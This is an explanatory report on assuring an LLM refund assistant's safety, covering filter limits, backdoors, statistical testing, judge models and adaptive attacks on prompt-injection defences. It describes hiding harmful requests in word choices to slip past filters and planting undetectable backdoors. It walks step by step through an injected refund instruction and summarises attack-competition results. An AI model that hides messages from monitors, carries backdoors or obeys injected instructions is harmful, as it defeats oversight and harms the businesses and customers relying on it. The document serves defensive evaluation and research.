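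The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits to anyone who has not solved the puzzle. A language model uses random bits to choose its words, so the attacker runs the model that generates innocent prompts and supplies these bits instead of random ones. The output is an ordinary-looking email whose choice of words encodes the harmful request.

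The LLM in the proof recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it could tell the attacker's email from an innocent one only by breaking the cryptography, which the proof assumes is impossible.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which a filter fails even when it has more computing time than the LLM. These versions need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but the LLM must help the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one.

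### What the theorem means for deployed filters

The theorem shows that some LLMs cannot be protected by a fast external filter, not that every deployed filter fails. Ball and colleagues concede that the LLM they construct may behave in a contrived way. A real model would behave like it only if someone built in the decoding procedure or training produced it by accident. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the theorem. The version of the paper that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR has a more modest title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

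Ball and colleagues defend the relevance of their result by citing a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed theoretical until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. The example shows that contrived weaknesses sometimes matter, but a retailer can't use it to judge how likely the weakness they identified is to matter. Attack experiments are better evidence of how often real filters fail.

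The theorem means that the retailer cannot argue in its assurance case that its prompt filter would make every LLM safe. It needs a further claim that this particular model does not decode hidden requests, and for a hosted model most of the evidence would have to come from the supplier.

The retailer may also be able to get around the theorem by making one of its premises false. If customers choose from a menu of eight reasons for a refund, each choice carries three bits, far too few to hide a puzzle. The retailer could also have a program reword each email before the assistant reads it, which might scramble the hidden bits. Ball and colleagues prove that a similar limit applies to rewording, but only for edits that a suitable watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) could survive.

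Ball and colleagues prove that filters on an LLM's output can fail too, even when they use more computing time than the LLM. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes that this proof assumes neither the LLM nor the filter can consult the standard that defines harm. That assumption may be realistic for a complicated business plan whose effects nobody can foresee, but it does not hold for a refund, which ordinary code can check.

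### Backdoors that the buyer cannot find

The problem of an untrusted supplier predates current LLMs, and the best-known theorem about it concerns classifiers. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds it accurate, but the company has planted a backdoor. For a fee, it tells applicants how to make a tiny change to the amount they request that guarantees approval.

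One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a check to the classifier that overrides its normal decision if certain small details of an application form a valid signature for the rest of it. If signatures are secure, no efficient procedure without the key can find even one application on which the original and altered classifiers differ. This works for any classifier, but someone who inspects the altered classifier's internals might notice the signature check.

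In another construction, the bank cannot detect tampering even with full access to the weights and training data. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. To detect this, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for simple networks with one hidden layer, and call it a proof of concept. Anyone who sees one altered application beside the original can work out the trigger and reuse it.

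Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same outputs but can't be changed by gradient descent, the standard training method. Randomized smoothing is more promising because its proof assumes nothing about $f$, so the guarantee holds even if a dishonest supplier built $f$. The bank can add enough noise to mask the trigger without having to find the backdoor. However, a supplier who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

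These theorems concern suppliers who control the training process or the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an outsider who can only plant examples in the training data has less power. The paper considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of planted examples. If training can install the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it by running the same training. An outsider cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn. Experiments on four LLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this pattern.

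The defender in Kaneko's paper needs the model's weights and labelled examples of triggers, and may have to repeat an expensive training run. A retailer that uses a hosted LLM cannot meet these requirements because it does not have the weights. A retailer with an open-weight LLM would still need examples of a trigger that it may not know exists.

### What the retailer can prove

If the spam filter uses logistic regression, the retailer can calculate exactly how far each email is from the boundary between the two labels. Cohen and colleagues give this distance as $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. In the earlier example of a film review, $z = w \cdot x + b$ was 0.833 and the weights included 2.5 and −5, so the distance is less than 0.15. Adding one word changes a word count by 1, so the proof doesn't cover even a one-word edit.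 A single extra negative word would lower $z$ to −4.17 and reverse the label. The retailer can use the same arithmetic to calculate how many words a spammer would need to add, but not whether the resulting email would still sell anything.

Smoothing becomes possible if the hosted LLM is restricted to the labels "spam" and "genuine", because the method needs only queries and a model that the supplier keeps fixed. At a hundred queries per second, the million samples that Chen and colleagues used would take almost three hours per email, and the certificate would cover the replacement of only a few words.

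No existing method proves that, for every possible email, the full assistant rarely gives a forbidden reply. The retailer can still prove some properties of the refund program, for example that it never pays out more than the customer paid, whatever command the LLM writes. That proof would hold even if the supplier had planted a backdoor in the LLM, but it doesn't cover the text of the assistant's replies.

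## Estimating failure rates by statistical testing

No proof covers the text of the assistant's replies, so the retailer has to run the assistant on some emails and count its failures. The calculation is the same as for the spam filter, but fewer of the conditions that make the calculation valid hold for the assistant.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails on a share $p$ of the emails it receives. One randomly chosen test passes with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. If this probability is 5% or less, a clean result would be surprising from a system that fails so often. Engineers then claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below $p$. The number of tests they need is

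$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

It takes 2,995 tests without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and about 3 million to support a claim that it is below one in a million. If the plan allows one failure, the first claim needs about 4,740 tests. Even then, a system with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand emails would pass the test about one time in twenty.

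The failure rate a company needs depends on how much its system is used. If a supplier's model answers 10 million queries and fails on one in a million, the probability of at least one failure is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^7}$, or 99.995%. At the same rate, a retailer whose assistant answers 100,000 emails a year would have less than a 10% chance of a failure that year. If the rate were one in a thousand, the retailer should expect a hundred failures a year.

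The bound depends on four conditions:

- The tests are random draws from real use.
- The tests are independent of one another.
- The engineers can tell correctly whether the system failed.
- The system in service is the one they tested.

### Why testing alone cannot support very low rates

A catastrophic failure in an airliner has to be rarer than about once in $10^9$ flying hours. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot establish such a rate. After $n$ hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another $n$ hours without one is only about 50–50. One way to get this figure is to assume beforehand that every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which makes the chance that $n$ more tests will pass after $n$ clean ones $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, or close to one half. A claim about a billion hours therefore needs about a billion hours of testing, which would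 take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

Aircraft makers get around this by examining the design and construction for faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if the examination leaves them 95% confident that there are none, $n$ hours without failure make another $10n$ likely. A simple model shows that nearly all the confidence in those further hours comes from the examination. Suppose the system has no faults with probability 95%, and otherwise fails at some unknown rate. Whatever that rate is, the chance of another $10n$ hours without failure after the first $n$ is at least 96%, but it was already at least 95% before any testing. Testing mostly rules out faults that would quickly cause failures.

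The same reasoning lets a manufacturer begin with a limited deployment. If a new fleet will fly $10^5$ hours in its first year, $10^4$ hours of testing can support that year's operation, and a first year without failures helps to support the second. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the criticism that early users bear more risk than later ones.

The retailer could argue this way about its refund program, because a reviewer can check a few lines of ordinary code for faults, but not about the filter or the LLM, which nobody believes are free of faults. Without that prior confidence, a feasible amount of testing can support claims of failure rates around one in a thousand, which Bloomfield and Rushby class as weak assurance. They class one in a million as modest and one in a billion as strong.

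### Random draws from real use

For the spam filter, the retailer can draw emails at random from last month's inbox and have staff label them. The sample gradually goes out of date. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, points out that a model can become less accurate as its data changes while processor and memory readings stay normal. The retailer therefore needs to draw and label a fresh sample regularly.

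Before launch, customers have not yet written to the assistant, so there are no real conversations to sample. The retailer has old emails, but customers wrote them to human staff and may write differently to a machine. The assistant's replies also affect what customers write next, so a test that uses only first emails leaves out the rest of each conversation.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried to solve this problem for its own models. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, keep the opening of each conversation, and have the new model write the next reply. In a study of GPT-5.4, they looked at categories of bad behaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Their own post on the paper reports that the simulation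 correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54%, barely better than chance, for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

Predicting a direction is easier than predicting a rate, and these results come from a company testing its own method. The method is hardest to apply to agents, because a realistic test has to reproduce the files and network services that an agent's actions affect. The retailer could replay its old emails through the assistant with a dummy refund program attached, but it would have to invent the courier's tracking page. Outsiders without private logs can start from public collections of chats, which Williams and colleagues found were still informative about rates of misbehaviour in real use.

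Replaying real conversations also helps because an LLM, unlike the spam filter, may behave differently when its input looks like a test. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators to report any sign in a model's output that it has recognised a test. It warns that the absence of such signs is little evidence that the model hasn't recognised one.

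### Repeated runs and independent tests

One run per email is enough for the filter but not for the assistant, which samples its words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single run can miss. Without using jailbreaks, they gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. For each request, they first took one reply, generated by selecting the most probable token at each step, and then sampled 10,000 replies. A judge model classified each reply as harmful or not.

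| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one run | Requests with at least one harmful reply, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would put 63% of the requests in that column even if the model never wrote anything harmful. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge used here makes fewer such mistakes, at least on that model's replies. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one email is a poor guide to the next.

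A hosted model's outputs can vary even when the temperature is set to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. The International Network notes that one cause is how the supplier groups requests into batches, and it advises running each test several times.

Repeated runs do not count as independent tests, though. Suppose the retailer's engineers collect ten replies to each of 300 emails and find no failures in the 3,000 replies. If failures occur at random regardless of the email, this supports a failure rate below 0.1%. But if some emails always cause a failure and the rest never do, the engineers have in effect run only 300 tests, which support a rate below 1%. The filter has a milder version of the same problem, because the engineers learn little more from 500 copies of one advertisement than from one copy.

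NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A retailer needs the second for its customers' emails, and that estimate is more uncertain because the test set is only a sample. NIST recommends a statistical model that splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. LLMs averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but they answered individual questions about simple tables more consistently than questions about logical fallacies. An engineer with a fixed budget would therefore add more questions to the table test and more repeats of each question to the fallacy test. The UK's AI Security Institute offers a similar tool, and warns that analyses which ignore how repeated answers are grouped by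 question can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do.

### When a model decides what counts as failure

The assistant's letters are harder to check than spam labels or refunds. People can read a few thousand letters, but larger tests usually rely on a judge model, whose mistakes matter most when failures are rare.

Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 replies, of which 10 are harmful. A judge flags 9 of those 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless replies, for a total of about 109. The share of flagged replies is almost eleven times the true failure rate.

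Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to correct for this. Let $t$ be the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, and $R$ the true failure rate. The judge then flags a share

$$R_J = f + (t - f)R$$

of all replies. Here $R_J$ is 0.01089, and solving for $R$ gives the correct answer, 0.001. But the engineers don't know $t$ and $f$ exactly. They have to estimate them by comparing the judge's decisions with human labels on a small sample. If they put $f$ at 0.9% instead of 1%, their estimate of $R$ more than doubles. If they put it at 1.1%, the estimate is negative.

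Feng and colleagues therefore require the flagged share to fall below the limit by a margin that allows for uncertainty in $t$ and $f$. They illustrate the method with a tolerated failure rate of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 labels from a judge. The method needs many more human labels when the tolerated rate is low. In the example above, with a limit of one in a thousand, people would by their formula have to label about 34,000 harmless replies to give even a flawless assistant a 50% chance of passing, however many replies the judge labelled. Without a judge, people would have to read only 2,995 replies. Feng and colleagues prove that a judge improves on direct human testing only if it is accurate enough.

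For rare failures, the judge is more useful if people read everything it flags. False alarms then add only reading time, and only missed failures distort the result. If the judge catches 90% of harmful replies, the retailer needs about 3,330 replies with no confirmed failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Staff would read about 33 false alarms. This works only if the judge does catch 90% of the failures this assistant produces.

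A catch rate measured elsewhere may not hold for the retailer's assistant. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges that score well on ordinary data can become unreliable when attackers distort the replies or when another model writes them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges recognise explicit violence fairly well but are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. This second result is a concern for the retailer if the assistant explains payment by instalments.

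The false alarm rate can also be far higher than 1%. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that take audio input, compares a judge's verdicts with human labels on 500 replies. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe replies, but also 43 of the 314 safe ones (13.7%). All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, such as by explaining why the request was dangerous. At that rate, the judge in the earlier example would have raised almost 1,370 false alarms.

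The International Network advises checking a judge against human labels on a representative sample and considering several judges. It also suggests prediction-powered inference, which combines many judge labels with a few human ones to estimate a rate. Feng and colleagues found that this method often detects a safe model more reliably than their own, though it reveals less about the judge's errors.

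### Keeping the system unchanged

The filter changes only when the retailer retrains it, so the retailer knows when it has changed. The assistant changes whenever someone edits its prompt or documents, or when the supplier updates the model, which the supplier may do without announcing it. Strictly, failure-free tests run before any such change no longer support the claim.

Models with the same name can differ between hosts. The International Network warns that a supplier may store the weights at lower precision or configure the software wrongly, and that such changes are hard to detect from average scores. It advises evaluators to record the model version, the host and every setting, and to investigate large differences from published results.

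The guidance deals mainly with tests of what a model can do. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and tests of agents and attacks. The retailer can therefore use the guidance for statistical advice, but not for designing the test of its refund assistant.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test with no failures does not measure how close each reply came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this information to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. It measures each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 can still look safe in a single run.

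The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then for high scores they assume

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The method fits the constants $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies $-\ln p$ for the riskiest query by the same factor. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 emails has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$, so the exponent shrinks by a third. It should shrink by another third, to about −2.67, for 10,000 emails, and then to about −1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 emails would therefore cause a failure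 about once in 60 runs.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models, each before and after it was trained to follow instructions, using 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts of misuse from 900 requests to 90,000 were that accurate 86% of the time.

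On average, the forecast was still wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring such forecasts with a formula that can penalise the two kinds of error differently, since underestimates miss real failures and overestimates waste auditors' time.

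Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without sampling any replies. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of its runs. To sample 100 replies to each of 1,000 emails, the retailer would have to pay for 100,000 replies and find a judge for all of them.

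Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by sampling from an altered version of the model. They adjust the model's internal values so that it writes harmful replies more often, then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the alteration makes a reply a hundred times more likely, that reply counts as one hundredth of a failure. Their method estimated probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But it requires access to the model's parameters, so a retailer using a hosted model can't apply it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for models whose internals the tester cannot see, and uses it to estimate how often ten open-weight and two frontier models consume extreme amounts of computation. The estimates varied substantially with the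 model and the assumed distribution of prompts.

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that only their number grows. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers what happens when the test lacks a rare kind of input. If one prompt in 100 million is of that kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The forecast will then tend to be too low. A product recall could also make the retailer's forecast too low by bringing in complaints unlike any in its test set.

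Jones and colleagues also assume that nobody adapts their queries to the model's replies. This is reasonable for honest customers with ordinary complaints, but someone who wants a forbidden refund can read the assistant's refusal, rewrite the email and try again. Those emails are not random draws from ordinary use, so neither 3,000 tests without a failure nor a forecast based on them puts an upper limit on how often that person will succeed.

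## Attack experiments on jailbreaks and prompt injection

To learn how often a determined customer could get a forbidden refund, the retailer has to attack its own assistant or pay others to do it. Researchers have run such experiments on image classifiers for more than a decade and have found that the result depends heavily on how hard the tester tries.

### How classifier defences fell

Researchers have often broken defences for image classifiers published at leading conferences, using variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, blame this on weak testing. A defence looks strong if its inventors test it only against existing attacks or attacks that use little computing power. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. For example, if a company adds a detector that flags altered pictures, an attack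 aimed only at the classifier may set off the detector. But by 2017 researchers had shown that an attacker can search for a picture that fools both the classifier and the detector.

In most of computer security, people find the best attacks and use programs as tools. Image classifiers were an exception, because a program that followed the gradient (how the error changes with each colour value) could find worst cases far more reliably than any person, using little compute. People still had to adapt the code to each defence. The search gave researchers a demanding, repeatable test, and it also helped defenders. Classifiers trained on a fixed set of altered pictures quickly failed against new attacks, whereas running the search during training produced real resistance to the kind of attack used there.

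### Why the search works badly on text

The same approach is much weaker against LLMs, because text is discrete and can't be changed in small steps along a gradient. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, the best-known gradient attack on LLMs, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of only 20 tokens. Rando and colleagues add that such attacks typically produce gibberish, while many successful attacks rely on role-play, long conversations or social engineering, which are hard to express as a quantity to maximise.

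A search also needs a measure of how close each failed attempt came to succeeding. A classifier's probabilities provide one, but an attempt to obtain a refund either works or doesn't, and a search with only yes-or-no feedback is close to guessing. In one of their attacks, Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second LLM rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Such ratings can mislead, and in another of their experiments the attacking program found inputs that scored well without achieving the attack's goal, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

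People may disagree about whether a jailbreak succeeded, whereas an image classifier that labels a cat as guacamole is clearly wrong. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four families of attack, all of which repeat the same loop of proposing an input, scoring the result, keeping the best candidates and trying again:

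- Gradient attacks need the model's weights. The researchers considered them unreliable and used one against a single defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking LLM on its own successes. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case, and the researchers gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
- Search has an LLM write variations on stored earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per test case.
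- Human red-teaming (attacks by people whom someone has invited to find weaknesses) took the form of an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The paper's threat models range from attackers who have the model's full weights to attackers who see only its output. All of them assume ample computing power, because the researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much computing power that would take.

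| Defence | Approach | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Mark the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Add a protective prompt found by optimisation | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Train the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
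| StruQ | Train the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screen text with a separate detector | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screen text with a separate detector | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Screen text with a separate detector | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Search | 90% |
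| Data Sentinel | Check whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Run the agent again without the user's request and compare its actions | Search | 89% |

The search results are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a modified Llama model. Previously reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

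The MELON experiments also show roughly how much an attacker gains by adapting to the defence. On a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker knew it fully. Even the attack without that knowledge was far stronger than a fixed list of old prompts.

### Why fixed test sets misled

Many of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work while an attacker's text sits in something it reads, such as a calendar entry. AgentDojo's fixed attack template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer who added a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini and tested it only with the template could therefore have recorded no successful attacks and wrongly credited the filter.

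*Assurance 2.0* requires evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation, which such a result doesn't do. The retailer can avoid this mistake by first running its attacks with the assistant's defences switched off. Attacks that fail even then can't be used to show that the defences work.

Fixed sets of attacks also become outdated because developers train on them. For many machine learning tasks, a model that has learned only familiar cases is still partly useful, but an attacker can choose an unfamiliar case. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with reported attack success rates near zero on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

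### What the percentages can and cannot compare

Nasr and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the defences. They kept each defence's original test where they could, and these tests measure different things. An attack succeeded against StruQ if the model printed a chosen phrase, against RPO if it produced harmful text, and against MetaSecAlign if an agent took an unauthorised action. They also picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence.

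Comparisons are safer when they use the same benchmark and underlying model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 81% with Protect AI. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 74% to 39%. Some defences therefore had an effect, though Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the low figures. They conclude that such detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers, but only as one part of a defence.

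Results for the human attackers depend even more on how one counts success. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% within 800 queries. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, so much of the human advantage came from the number of people trying. In one challenge from the same contest, protected by MELON, 0.4% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. This rate counts individual submissions, many of them by beginners, rather than scenarios that at least one person broke.

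Comparing success rates per submission can make a defence look harmful. In one challenge on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. PromptGuard only blocks text, so it is unlikely to have helped the attackers. A more plausible explanation is that different people, with different amounts of practice, attempted the two versions.

The twelve defences also exclude an important group, agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues skipped these agents because the attacks would necessarily have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that such designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

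### Why a hostile email works on the assistant

Prompt injection works because an LLM receives instructions and data through the same channel. Suppose a customer has opened a kettle and wants a refund, although the shop refunds only unopened goods. The customer sends an email containing a passage worded as an instruction to pay. The attack then takes four steps:

1. The retailer's software joins the system prompt, the email and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens.
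2. Training has made the LLM likely to follow instructions, and nothing in its calculation of the next token reserves that tendency for the retailer's own words.
3. If the customer's passage makes the refund command probable enough, the LLM writes the command.
4. The refund program receives a correctly formed command and, unless it makes its own checks, pays.

Programmers largely fixed the similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, but an LLM has no separate channel for data. The retailer can put markers around the email, but the markers are tokens too, and the LLM has only learned from examples how much weight to give them. The retailer also can't tell the assistant to ignore every request in an email, because honest customers make requests too.

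The same email can at worst end up in the wrong folder when it reaches the spam filter, because the filter cannot issue a refund or send out another customer's address.

Restricting the retailer's hosted LLM to the labels "spam" and "genuine" would leave it open to prompt injection but limit the harm to a wrong label. Nasr and colleagues tested a similar case when they attacked the Data Sentinel defence. They gave an LLM one of two labelling tasks, judging the sentiment of a text or detecting spam, and tried to make it do the other. The LLM did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence.

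### Large competitions

Public competitions have produced far more attacks than a laboratory team could write. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 LLMs and broke the agents' rules over 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. The paper's breakdown gives higher average success rates, 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones, so it must count or weight attempts differently there. For prohibited actions, the category closest to a forbidden refund, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. When the organisers replayed a selection of attacks, most models failed on nearly every target behaviour within ten queries.

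It isn't obvious which of these rates applies to the retailer. The customer's email is a direct attack in NIST's classification, but if the software delivers it as the result of a tool call, the LLM receives it in the same form as an indirect attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition devoted to indirect attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI developers, whose staff helped write the paper. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

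The organisers wrote 41 scenarios covering agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it. A program checked the action, and a judge model usually checked whether the final reply showed signs of the attack. Staff who read only the replies would likewise not notice if a refund assistant paid out and then replied normally.

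Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tool-using agents, the type closest to the retailer's assistant, were the easiest to attack, with 4.8% of attempts succeeding across all models. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas, even over about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5.

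Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates are averages over all participants, and a skilled attacker with the same information would succeed more often than the average participant. The rates also exclude attacks that take several messages, which any customer of the retailer could try.

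The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. No attack that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A test set collected from weak models can therefore make a strong model look nearly invulnerable.

A large collection of attacks may also contain few different ideas. In this competition, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger set of attacks may just repeat the same one. If the retailer's red team reports a thousand failed attacks, the retailer should ask how many different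 approaches they include.

### The rates developers publish

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The most useful cards state how many attempts the attacker had. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's early figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the Opus 5 card's results on Gray Swan's newer benchmark.

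| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, without safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 writing code, without safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
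| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta), newer Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), newer Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |

The chance that an attack succeeds depends heavily on the number of attempts, but the rate for many attempts can't be reliably calculated from the rate for one. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed with probability $1 - 0.953^{100}$, or about 99%. The measured figure is 63%, probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. The retailer therefore needs a rate for its own refund command, since an average over other companies' tasks could be far too high or too low.

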